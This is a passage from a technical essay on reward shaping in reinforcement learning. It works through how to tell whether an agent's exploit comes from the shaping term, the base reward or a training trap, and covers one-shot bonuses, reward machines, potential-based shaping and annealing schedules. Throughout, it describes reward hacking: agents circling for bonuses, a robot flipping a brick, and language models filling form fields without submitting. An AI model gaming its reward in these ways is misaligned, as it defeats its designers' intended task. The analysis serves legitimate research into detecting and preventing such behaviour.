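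The first two robots behave identically, but stepping on and off the marker earns almost five times as much as delivering the sample when the bonus is 0.1, and about half as much when it is 0.01. The robot with the smaller bonus is therefore stuck in a behavior that earns less than delivering the sample would.

In the last row, both terms are faulty, but the check reveals only one fault. The base reward R gives no reward for stepping on and off the marker, so this comparison doesn't reveal the fault in R. If the designer removes the bonus and retrains, the robot will walk straight to the bench without the sample. A second check then gives 0.97 for the empty walk and 0.93 for the delivery, which shows that R is also faulty. The designer could have found this fault earlier by also scoring an empty walk in the first check.

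Shaping can also hide a fault in R. Suppose R rewards the robot for arriving, with or without the sample, and the designer replaces the marker bonus with 0.05 for picking up the sample. Delivering the sample now earns 0.98 and arriving without it earns 0.97, so the best policy is the intended one. But if the designer later removes the shaping because the robot no longer seems to need it, the robot can earn more by leaving the sample behind.

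### Choosing a fair comparison

The corrected trajectory has to be one the agent could follow with its own sensors and actions. It should start in the same state as the original and run to the end of the episode. In a random environment, the designer again has to average the returns.

A person can steer the agent through a correction, or a planning program can supply one. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a way to generate such alternatives automatically. The method selects part of an agent's trajectory, creates a different continuation from the same state, and shows the average reward of each to a person trying to understand a learned reward function. Totals are better than averages for finding exploits. In the first row of the grid example, the delivery earns an average of about 0.14 per step and stepping on and off the marker earns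 only 0.05, but the robot can earn far more in total by never finishing.

An inefficient correction can also give a misleading result. If the corrected robot wanders for 100 steps before delivering the sample, it may earn less than the robot at the marker, even when a direct delivery would earn more. The designer should therefore include both the best known solution and the smallest correction in the comparison.

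If the corrected trajectory earns more than the unwanted behaviour under both rewards, the unwanted behaviour isn't optimal for either of them. R + F may still be unsafe, because some other exploit could earn more than both trajectories. The comparison also doesn't identify what went wrong in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's unexplained loops under exact potential-based shaping are an example of this case.

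### Three experiments that can confirm the diagnosis

Calculated returns may not match the rewards the training program uses, for instance because of a coding error. Three experiments test the diagnosis on the training program itself. The first two need a policy that already does the task, which the designer can get from demonstrations, a planner or an earlier training run.

One test is to train the competent policy under R + F. If the policy drifts away from the task while its shaped return rises, some other behaviour gets a higher return under R + F. In the grid with a bonus of 0.1, a robot that steps off the marker and back on by chance gains about 0.10 from the extra bonus and loses about 0.02 by delivering later, so training reinforces the detour. If the policy keeps doing the task, the original agent probably failed to find that behaviour.

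The designer has to record both the base return and the shaped return. If both fall, training is destroying a good policy without finding a better one. This can happen when the algorithm starts with a competent policy but untrained estimates of future reward. A policy that stays on task is weak evidence against an exploit if it never tries the unwanted behaviour, so some episodes should start in the middle of that behaviour.

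One test is to train the same policy on R alone. If the policy stays on task under R but drifts under R + F, the shaping is at fault. If it drifts under R alone and its base return rises, the base reward is at fault. In the third row of the grid example, the robot would stop collecting the sample and its base return would rise from 0.93 to 0.97, which a designer who looked only at the return would count as an improvement.

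Training on R should start from a competent policy. An agent that trains from scratch may fail simply because it never finds the reward. In DoorKey, for example, agents without shaping rarely completed the task, although the reward for reaching the goal specified it correctly.

**Vary the weight of the shaping reward.** Let w be a number that multiplies F. The unwanted and corrected trajectories have equal returns when

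w = [R(corrected) − R(unwanted)] / [F(unwanted) − F(corrected)]

In the first row of the grid example, this gives 0.932 / (4.925 − 0.098) ≈ 0.19, or a marker bonus of about 0.019. If agents deliver the sample when the bonus is below roughly that value and stay at the marker when it is above, the shaping is very likely at fault. If they still leave the sample behind when w is zero, the base reward is at fault. In a learning trap, the switch from delivering to staying is more likely to depend on the random seed and the length of training.

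| Experiment | Shaping at fault | Base reward at fault | Training at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent policy, trained on R + F | Drifts | Drifts | Stays |
| Competent policy, trained on R alone | Stays | Drifts | Stays |
| Different shaping weights | Changes near the calculated threshold | Fails even at zero | Changes at no predictable weight |

Some training methods rescale rewards, which hides the shaping weight at which agents start to fail. In Wang's household tasks, for example, agents collapsed at all three shaping weights. The shaping reward could still be the cause, so the designer has to include a weight of zero or turn off the rescaling to find out.

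### Which reward term drives the agent's decisions?

With many reward terms, the designer may not know which one to vary. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) have the agent learn a separate estimate of future reward for each term. The agent uses the weighted sum of these estimates to improve its policy. They also measure each term's influence, which is how much the next adjustment to the agent's action would change if that term were removed. A term that adds the same large amount whatever the agent does has a high value but almost no influence.

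They used this to examine a simulated two-legged walker that earned reward for moving forward on an obstacle course and lost reward for falling. An untrained walker falls far more often than it makes progress. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the agent predicted almost no forward progress. In many early episodes, it stood still.

MacGlashan and colleagues then started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, these agents made significantly more progress early on than agents trained with the full penalty throughout. The full-penalty agents also learned to walk eventually, so the reward function had the right optimum and standing still was a trap in the learning process.

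MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the influence estimates describe what the agent expects under its present policy, and can't predict what it would learn with different weights. A term with a strong influence may also be working as intended. In a spacecraft-landing task, agents learned to land even though the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

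The separate estimates can also expose faults outside the reward. In the landing task, the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before it gave the landing reward. The agent's observations stayed the same during this wait, so it could not predict how soon the reward would come. Its estimates became much more accurate when MacGlashan and colleagues added to its observations how long the spacecraft had been still. Under the reward table, this problem would be a training fault, but the fix is to change what the agent observes.

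### A good distance reward that agents could not learn from

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example of a fault in training. The base reward was 1 if an episode ended at the goal and 0 otherwise. To help, Trott and colleagues replaced the 0 with minus the final distance from the goal, so an agent that ended 3 units away received −3. The agent received this reward only once per episode, so it could not collect more by circling or waiting.

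In a two-dimensional maze, agents trained with PPO on the distance reward did not reach the goal in any of five runs. They learned to follow a corridor that ended near the goal but did not lead to it. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze also got stuck at the wall between itself and the goal.

The table shows that in both mazes, stopping at the wall earns 0 under the base reward and a negative amount under the distance reward, while reaching the goal earns 1 under both. The agents that stopped at the wall were therefore not exploiting the distance reward. To earn more, they first had to move away from the goal, and small changes to their policy only earned them less.

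Agents can get stuck even when they never have to move away from the goal. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to match a picture. Suppose the picture has 10 lit pixels and the grid starts dark. Switching on a random pixel has a 10/169 (about 6%) chance of reducing the number of errors, and otherwise increases it. The agents learned to stop switching pixels. Agents that had to build structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

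Trott and colleagues fixed the training with a method called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts from the same start, and each earns extra reward for ending far from where the other ended. If both attempts keep ending at the same wall, this gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere. The algorithm usually learns only from the attempt that ended further from the goal, unless the closer one succeeded. Agents trained this way found the goal in all five runs of the two-dimensional maze and also learned the pixel and Minecraft tasks.

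Removing the distance reward would not have been enough. Two methods designed for rare rewards each found the goal in only one of five runs of the two-dimensional maze. In the pixel task, a different standard algorithm gradually learned from a version of the distance reward that was given throughout the episode. This also suggests that the stated objective was not the problem, although the reward's timing changed along with the algorithm, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

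The distance reward keeps the right optimum only if some policy can reach the goal reliably. Suppose the agent can either stop 0.5 units from the goal every time or try to reach it, succeeding with probability p and otherwise ending 2 units away. Under the distance reward, trying has the higher expected return only if p is above 50%, but under the base reward, trying is better at any p above zero. If the best agent succeeds only 40% of the time, stopping short becomes a shaping exploit.

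### The robot that turned the brick over

A simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm turned the red brick upside down and left it on the table.

They present this as a badly stated outcome, and the check supports this if the height reward is the base reward. If the bricks are equally tall, the red brick's bottom face is one brick height above the table whether the brick is stacked on the blue one or upside down on the table. The arm can turn a brick over sooner than it can stack one, so it earns at least as much by turning it over. A better statement of the outcome would also require the red brick to be upright and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

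The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), describes the reward differently. It defines success as having the bricks stacked and adds rewards for reaching and grasping the first brick. In one early version, the experimenters measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm turned the brick over to collect it. By this account, the faulty term was part of the shaping.

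The final version gave a reward of 1 for each step with the bricks stacked and 0.25 for each step with the brick lifted. If the faulty version used the same amounts, an arm that turned the brick over by step 10 of a 150-step episode would collect 35, while an arm that grasped the brick at step 20 and stacked it at step 50 would collect about 108. Stacking would then earn more under both R and R + F, which suggests a learning trap. The mistake in the grasping reward created the trap, but a better learner could still have learned to stack.

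Popov and colleagues also trained the arm to grasp the brick as a separate task. If they had measured height from the wrong point in that task, the fault would have been in the base reward. The same arm movement can lead to any of these diagnoses, depending on what the designer declared as the task and how much reward each term gave.

Another of their agents held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it gained the stacking reward. Holding the brick earns a certain 0.25 per step, and a successful stack earns 1 per step. If a failed attempt loses all later grasping reward, trying to stack is better only above a success rate of about 25%. An agent early in training may not reach that rate, though a skilled one can easily exceed it.

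One of their experiments is evidence that the stacking reward describes the task correctly. Agents that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing from this reward alone. In another condition, agents started from states along a trained controller's successful attempts, so some episodes began with most of the work done, and all ten agents learned to stack from the same reward within a million steps. The agents needed help finding the reward, but that help did not have to come from a shaping term.

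### Why the base reward has to come first

If a designer writes a single formula and doesn't say which parts define the task, the base objective R can't be calculated separately. The CoastRunners case is ambiguous for this reason. A designer could also avoid blame by deciding after a failure that the term that caused it was only shaping, so it is best to write down R before training.

Among the driving papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues closely examined eight that used reward shaping. Only three reported return, and most compared trained cars by other measures. This made it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward function or from an algorithm that had failed to maximize it. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the base return and the shaped return separately.

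A designer may also learn from watching an agent that the declared task was incomplete. Knox and colleagues consider changing the base reward legitimate in that case, but only to make it a better measure of the desired outcome. If the designer changes it to make learning easier, an agent may succeed under the new base reward without succeeding at the task.

Bahrpeyma recommends that robotics researchers test deliberately misleading guidance. Such a test could show whether a diagnostic procedure works. For example, a designer could add a marker bonus known to be too large, train an agent, and see whether the procedure identifies the bonus.

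### Can a program find the fault automatically?

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests a much simpler detector on rewards written by language models. After 500 trial episodes, it flags possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It also warns that the shaping may be too weak if the average is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. The language model uses these warnings to revise the reward up to three times before a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

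The main rule can detect a pattern like the circling under DoorKey's forward-step bonus, but it can't distinguish an exploit from unfinished learning. An agent that earns 0.3 for picking up a key and 0.3 for opening a door, but has only started to reach the goal, triggers the warning even though it is making progress. An agent that farms a bonus for most of the episode and then finishes has a high success rate and triggers no warning. The paper says that a warning is not proof of reward hacking.

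The complete method produced large gains on two tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and open a locked room off a corridor. The table gives average success rates at the end of training, mostly over ten seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards.

| How the reward was made | DoorKey, eight by eight | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
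| One attempt, with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using only success rates and rewards | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using those numbers and a general list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the full set of warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The numbers alone were much less useful than the full feedback. Much of the gain came from a fixed list of common faults, which the language model could have received without a detector. The full warnings beat the fixed list by 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant.

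A stricter test gave three language models the complete description of the environment and the list of faults from the start, then compared each model's first reward function with its revised one on both tasks. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six changes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another method generated two rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice without warnings. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, it did at least as well on average as the detector. The experiments therefore support giving the model a list of faults and letting it try more than once, but they don't show that the detector's warnings add much.

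They also measure only whether success improves after a warning, not whether the warning was correct. The paper suggests that false alarms may have occurred on KeyCorridor because success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the reward-hacking rule, but this comparison used only three seeds. In the same test, success fell from 71% to 18% when they removed a third rule, meant for agents that have stopped improving. That rule needs more than 1,000 trial episodes and could never have been triggered, so the fall must have come from differences between runs.

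A second test, however, suggests that false alarms were not the problem. If they were, a higher reward cutoff should have helped by producing fewer warnings. Instead, average success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0. These averages come from at most five seeds and vary widely, so they don't show that more warnings help either. It remains unclear whether the rule raised false alarms on KeyCorridor.

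The rule gave false alarms on two simulated running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the running agent's returns were around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Replacing the rule with one that checked for falling or stagnant returns stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents.

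For the hopping robot, the main problem was too little training. With the standard reward, its average return was 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Agents whose rewards the language model had revised in response to the false alarms reached only 525 after 1,600 episodes, including the trials.

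## Do one-shot bonuses and added memory remove the exploit?

When an agent collects a shaping reward again and again, the simplest fix is to give the bonus for each achievement only once per episode, so that circling back earns nothing. But the agent then needs a record of what it has already collected, and it may still take long detours for a bonus or spend so much time on bonuses that it never finishes the task.

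### A limit on the total

A one-shot bonus is an auxiliary reward that the agent can collect only once per episode. In DoorKey, the agent would earn 0.2 the first time it picks up the key and nothing for later pickups. However long the episode lasts, the agent can't earn more from these bonuses than their sum.

Progress towards a goal is not a single event, but a designer can pay only for new records. Let m be the agent's smallest distance from the goal so far in the episode, and d′ its distance after the next step. The bonus is

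F = λ max(0, m − d′)

*GLST* (2026) uses this formula for a robot that has to reach one goal after another, with a new record for each goal. If the agent starts at distance 10 and λ is 0.1, it can earn at most 0.1 × 10 = 1. Suppose it walks to distance 6, earning 0.4, and then backs away to 9. It earns nothing on the way back to 6, and the next step, to 5, earns 0.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's circling agents collected 11 or more from a clipped distance bonus, whereas a record-based bonus on the same scale would have given them at most 1.

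In *Fiatlux*, Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same method to reward a simulated humanoid for climbing a ladder. The humanoid earns 500 for each metre it climbs above its previous greatest height, so climbing down and up again earns nothing.

But the limit applies only to the record term. The robot also earns up to 0.25 per step for touching the ladder with its hands and feet. Without discounting, holding on with all four limbs for the full 6,000 steps would earn 1,500, three times the bonus of 500 for reaching the top. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the value of holding on to at most 25.

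*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) turned the record into a penalty. Its humanoid, which learned to climb onto high platforms, lost 1 at every step that did not set a new record and nothing at steps that did. The size of the improvement made no difference, so the robot gained nothing by rushing and could wait for a secure hold. The total penalty has no fixed limit, because a stuck robot keeps losing reward. Like any per-step penalty, it could favor falling early, so the full reward includes a survival bonus to prevent that.

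### What if the agent can't see which bonuses it has collected?

Suppose an agent starts in cell 2 of the six-cell corridor, with the goal in cell 5 and a one-shot bonus of 0.5 in cell 0. The best plan is to collect the bonus and then walk to the goal. In cell 1, the agent should therefore go left before it has the bonus and right afterwards.

An agent that observes only its cell number can't follow this plan reliably. If it always goes left from cell 1, it collects the bonus but then never leaves cells 0 and 1, and if it always goes right, it never collects the bonus. The agent that always goes left looks like it's farming the bonus, although it earns nothing after its first visit.

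Q-learning can also misestimate the bonus. If the agent can't tell whether it has already received the key bonus, it has only one estimate for picking up the key, which averages over all pickups. With k pickups per episode, the average bonus is 0.2/k. In the earlier DoorKey example, repeated pickups were better than finishing if the bonus exceeded about 0.017. The agent may therefore keep returning to the key until it averages about 12 pickups per episode, even though the bonus totals only 0.2 per episode.

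The reward functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* could track which bonuses they had given during an episode. The agents saw only the objects in a seven-by-seven area, so a key on the floor can look the same whether or not the agent has already received the bonus for it.

State augmentation solves this by adding the missing information to the state. In the corridor, the state becomes the cell number plus a flag that is 0 before the agent collects the bonus and 1 afterwards. The reward again depends only on the current state and action, as standard learning algorithms assume. The agent can also learn a different action for each value of the flag.

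Because the flag never returns to 0 within an episode, a path that collects the bonus can't end in the state where it began. This means no positive-reward cycle can contain the bonus. A designer can confirm this by running the earlier cycle search on the augmented states.

For a record-based reward, the stored record replaces the flags. Wang and colleagues gave it to the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, because a critic that sees only the robot's current state may predict badly. They do not list the record among the policy's inputs. The policy can reasonably do without it in this task, since the robot should move towards its goal whatever its record, and the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

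### Reward machines and the cost of memory

With many subgoals, separate flags become hard to manage. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe the stages of a task with a small automaton called a reward machine. The designer names the events that matter, and each event can move the machine to a new state and produce a reward.

One of their tasks is to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the agent reaches the coffee. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. Walking to the office earns the reward only if the agent has coffee, but an agent that observes both its location and the machine's state faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

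A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can track whether the agent has visited a place but can't count visits without limit. One-shot bonuses only require tracking whether a visit has happened. An exact record distance can take infinitely many values, so the designer has to round it or store it outside the machine.

If the environment has S states and the memory can take M values, the augmented environment has up to S × M states. The table uses the earlier nine-by-nine grid, which has 324 states without memory.

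| What the agent remembers | Values of the memory | States in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five bonuses, in a fixed order | 6 | 1,944 |
| Record distance, in whole steps from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3,564 |
| Five bonuses, in any order | 2⁵ = 32 | 10,368 |
| Twenty bonuses, in any order | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | about 340 million |

Some combinations are impossible, so the true numbers are lower. A neural network needs only one extra input per flag, but it still has to learn how the flags should change its behaviour.

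Toro Icarte and colleagues speed up learning on the augmented states by reusing experience. After every step, their method works out what the reward and the next machine state would have been from each possible machine state, and the agent learns from all of these cases. So an agent that wanders into the office without coffee also learns how to get there with coffee. The method beat ordinary learning on the augmented states in all their experiments.

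The difference was largest for a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With the reuse method, the robot averaged nine laps per episode. A standard algorithm that also received the machine state as input did no better than chance after 30 million steps, so adding memory does not by itself make a rare reward easy to find.

### Detours and unfinished tasks

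Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and collecting a one-shot bonus of 0.5 adds 20 steps to the agent's route. The detour earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 more than the direct route, so the best policy takes it, as it would any detour shorter than 50 steps. If the step penalty is part of the base reward, this is still a shaping exploit, though the loss is limited to the length of the detour.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* acknowledges that its early reward has this kind of bias, because a longer path could earn slightly more. The agent could receive the early reward only once per location. The reward rose from zero at 200 metres from the goal to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived.

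The difference could be large in some street layouts. If locations are 10 metres apart on a straight street, one approach earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the goal reward before the agent arrives. An agent that turned back just outside the goal area and came in by another street could earn the same amount again. The paper reported only the rewards for reaching goals, so such detours could not inflate its results.

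Without discounting, a record-based distance bonus does not have this problem, because every route that reaches the goal earns the same total. With discounting, an agent can still gain by collecting part of the bonus early. Suppose a dead end leads from distance 10 to distance 2 in eight steps, while the real route takes 40 steps and gets closer than 10 only in the last ten. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and a goal worth 1, going directly to the goal earns about 1.38, while visiting the dead end first earns about 1.46.

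An agent may also collect bonuses without ever finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns that in web tasks, a model rewarded separately for filling in a field can learn to do so repeatedly without completing the form. One-shot bonuses would stop the repetition, but the model could still fill in every field once and never submit.

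Skipping the goal to collect one-shot bonuses can even be the best policy when time is short. Suppose a robot has 50 steps, each with a reward of −0.01. Reaching the goal, 40 steps away, gives a reward of 1. Five stations in the other direction give 0.3 each, but visiting them all takes all 50 steps, leaving no time to reach the goal. The total reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for going to the goal and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 for visiting the stations.

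### How large must the goal reward be?

With one-shot bonuses, a large enough goal reward can always make finishing the better choice, which was not true of repeatable bonuses in an undiscounted episode. Let G be the goal reward, c the cost per step and B the sum of all the one-shot bonuses. Suppose the agent knows a route that reaches the goal in N steps and collects bonuses worth A on the way. Without discounting, this route earns

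G + A − cN

An episode that never reaches the goal earns at most B, even if its steps cost nothing. If there are no other positive rewards, the route to the goal is therefore better than every unfinished episode when

G > B − A + cN

For the robot with the stations, B is 1.5, A is 0 and cN is 0.4, so a goal reward above 1.9 is enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a reward above 1.4 would also work because the robot incurs step costs when it visits the stations. For a record-based distance bonus, A equals B because an agent that reaches the goal collects the whole bonus, so G only has to exceed cN.

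The condition allows detours and assumes that the route always reaches the goal. If success is uncertain, bonuses can still favour a policy that reaches the goal less often but collects more reward on the way, as with the leftover potential in Hu and colleagues' reward.

*What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the agent achieves the real goal. Unfinished episodes then earn no bonuses. However, the agent gets no help before its first success, when it needs the bonuses most. It can also still gain reward by taking a detour on the way to the goal.

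### Four numbered flags

A potential function can remove these remaining biases if it depends on the augmented state. Let Φ be the sum of the one-shot bonuses collected so far. Each new bonus raises Φ by its own value, so without discounting the bonuses already have the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The only reason they are not potential-based is that Φ is not zero at the end of the episode.

Setting the final potential to zero makes the agent lose all its bonuses on the last step. In the detour example, it gains 0.5, loses 0.2 on the extra steps and loses the 0.5 at the end, so the detour lowers its total reward by 0.2. With discounting, the designer also has to multiply the next state's potential by γ.

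Having to return a large sum can make the goal unattractive to a beginner. When every subgoal is compulsory, the designer can avoid this by starting with a negative potential that rises to zero. Ng and colleagues did so in a grid world where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. They added the number of flags collected, n, to the state, and used the potential

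Φ₀ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The task has five subgoals, counting the goal itself, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is about halfway to the next one. If t is 10, the potential is −9 at the start, then −7, −5, −3 and −1 after the four flags in turn, and 0 at the goal. There was no discounting, so the shaping reward is 2 for each flag and 1 for the goal. It totals 9 in every completed episode, whatever route the agent takes.

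Because the flags are required, plain one-shot bonuses of 2 would also have added the same total to every completed episode. The potential-based version keeps its guarantee even when the designer adds discounting or optional subgoals. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned one and with no shaping, and found that potentials based on distance or subgoals can greatly reduce learning time.

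Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential automatically from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can trigger any event at will, and use value iteration to compute the value of each machine state. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the state before the agent has the coffee has value 0.9, and the state after has value 1. They use the negatives of these values, −0.9 and −1, as potentials.

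The best policy stays the same, but the immediate rewards are strange. Picking up the coffee earns 0, standing around earns 0.09 or 0.1, and stepping on a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0. With the opposite sign, stepping on a decoration would earn -0.9 or -1.0.

The negative potential nevertheless helped Q-learning in the grid worlds. One likely reason is that all value estimates started at 2, although the coffee task can't be worth more than 1. By Wiewiora's result, the shaping had the same effect as starting the estimates at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it, which is much closer to the true values. Shaping did not help in the continuous-state environments, where the agents used neural networks.

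Unreliable sensors can leave the agent unsure of the reward machine's state, so *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the expected potential. If the agent is 80% sure that it has the coffee, the potential is 0.8 times the value with coffee plus 0.2 times the value without. A false detection then earns no lasting reward, because the potential changes back when the agent corrects its belief. A plain one-shot scheme would let the agent keep the bonus for the false detection and give it nothing for the real event.

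### Paying for progress once or at every step

Direct comparisons between a one-shot bonus and the same bonus given repeatedly are hard to find. The closest recent experiment is in *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The agent is a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that looks at a series of images and has to save information it will need after an image disappears. A program checks which subgoals the agent has met, and the potential is roughly the share of subgoals met so far.

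One version of the reward function rewarded changes in the potential, and another gave the potential itself as reward at every step. The difference matters for an agent that could stop short of an answer. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and has five equal subgoals, the last of which is the answer. If the reward at every step is the potential, an agent that meets four subgoals on the first step and never answers earns 0.8 × 10 = 8, while one that progresses steadily and answers on the last step earns 5.5. If only changes in the potential are rewarded, the first agent earns 0.8 and the second earns 1.

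The table shows how often the trained agents gave a correct answer with all the required evidence.

| Reward for progress | 500 test tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in potential | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Potential at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

The 3.2-point gap between the top and bottom rows on the larger set is statistically significant (p = 0.011). Rewarding progress at every step also did slightly worse than not rewarding it at all. In a similar comparison, Hu and colleagues also found no advantage in giving a reward at every turn.

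Agents may not have withheld answers to keep collecting reward, even though their success rate was lower. Chen and colleagues' training method strengthens or weakens each action mainly according to that action's own reward, not the rewards that follow. If agents receive the potential as a reward at every step, a useless action still brings some reward as long as earlier progress stands, so training can reinforce it.

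The agent could also lose the better reward after earning it, unlike a one-shot bonus. If the agent corrupts a saved record, it loses the credit for that record and for every subgoal that depends on it. With one-shot bonuses, it would keep that credit and have less reason to protect the record.

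## Does fading out the shaping reward, or rewriting it as a potential, solve the problem?

Annealing gradually removes the shaping reward F by training the agent on R + wF and lowering the weight w from 1 to 0. The final objective is R alone, so a shaping exploit can no longer be the best policy. But the agent still has the behavior and estimates it learned under the earlier objectives, and further training may not correct them.

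### When does the best policy change back?

In the six-cell corridor with a clipped bonus and γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth beside the goal is better than entering it if each step closer earns more than about 0.0205. If the bonus starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by a shrinking weight w, entering the goal becomes the best policy again once w falls below 0.205.

How much training is left at that point depends on the schedule. A linear schedule lowers w by the same amount at every step. A cosine schedule falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end:

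w = ½ (1 + cos πx)

where x is the share of training completed. *PhysEDA* (2026), a method for electronic design automation, uses a cosine schedule over 200 rounds of training, so that the shaping strongly guides early exploration and then ends without an abrupt cut. The table applies both schedules to the corridor.

| Bonus at the start | Best policy changes back at w = | Training left, linear | Training left, cosine |
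| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 41% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.0205 | 2% | 9% |

With a bonus of 1 and a linear schedule, circling is the best policy for 98% of training. A designer can avoid this by starting with a smaller bonus or by continuing to train after w has reached zero.

### Why can behaviour lag behind?

Suppose the designer switches off the bonus of 0.1 all at once. By then, a Q-learning agent in cell 4 estimates the value of stepping back at about 5 and of entering the goal at about 1. Circling no longer earns anything, but the agent updates its estimate for each step in the loop using its estimate for the next one, which is also too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, both estimates therefore fall by only about 0.1% per lap. The agent needs at least 1,500 laps before its estimate for stepping back drops below its estimate for entering the goal, and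 probably more, because its estimates for the other cells are too high as well. If the designer instead lowers the bonus over several hundred thousand steps, the estimates have time to fall with it.

Fading out the shaping reward slowly doesn't help an agent that has never entered the goal. Its value estimate for entering is still the initial 0, while its estimates for circling shrink towards 0 but stay positive. If the agent always takes the highest-valued action, it will circle forever.

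Random exploration solves this in cell 4, where one random step reaches the goal, but it helps much less if the agent farms a bonus ten cells from the goal. If 10% of its actions are random and half of those go towards the goal, the chance of ten such steps in a row is about one in ten trillion. Many designers also reduce exploration during training, so the agent may explore least when the shaping reward disappears.

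Agents that learn action probabilities directly can also get stuck, because the training signal for an action shrinks as the action becomes rarer. The same thing happened with the language models that stopped answering questions.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) studies a related problem in a simplified model of learning from rare rewards. For a wide range of settings, a trivial solution competes with the rewarded one, and even an agent heading for the rewarded solution can approach it exponentially slowly. The paper recommends starting with a large target and shrinking it as the agent improves, so the agent keeps receiving informative rewards. Similarly, a designer should keep the shaping reward until the agent reaches the goal regularly.

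### Fading by time or by success

A schedule based on success lowers the weight w only once the agent performs well enough. Li and Shi, for example, faded out their rule-based rewards once their language-model agents followed the rules reliably. But if an agent farms a bonus and never finishes the task, its success rate stays at zero, so w never falls and the exploit remains. A schedule based on time avoids this deadlock but may remove the shaping reward before the agent has learned anything. A designer can combine the two and lower w when the agent succeeds often enough or when a deadline passes.

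*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) questions the common practice of changing reward weights in a straight line. It proposes measuring how hard it is for the agent to adapt at each point (the "friction") and choosing the schedule that keeps the total difficulty low. In the corridor, this would probably mean lowering w slowly around 0.205, where the agent's behaviour has to change.

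### Raising a penalty to its true value

Knox and colleagues propose a schedule in the opposite direction for self-driving cars. The collision penalty starts small, so that a beginner doesn't learn to stay parked, and rises to its true value as the car improves. The true reward stays fixed, while the shaping reward offsets part of each collision penalty by an amount that shrinks to zero.

The earlier comparison between trying and doing nothing shows how fast the penalty can rise. With a goal reward of 10 and an effort cost of 1, an agent with success rate p gains by trying if the collision penalty is below

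(10p − 1) / (1 − p)

| Success rate | Highest penalty at which trying pays |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 20 |

Suppose the true penalty is 20, and a fixed schedule has raised the penalty to 8 while the agent still succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent then loses an average of 5.4 per attempt and may stop trying.

A schedule based on success avoids that, but the penalty may never reach its true value. If the agent never succeeds more than 50% of the time, the penalty stays at 8 and the agent keeps trying, although doing nothing would be better under the true penalty. The designer therefore has to evaluate the final agent with the full penalty.

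Knox and colleagues did not test their proposal. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested a similar schedule on simulated robots. Their agents first trained only on rewards that help with the task, which could include shaping. The designers then phased in penalties for things like jerky movement and effort, using the reward

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

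with w rising from 0 to a target value. The comparison agents trained with the target weight from the start.

| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Penalties phased in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
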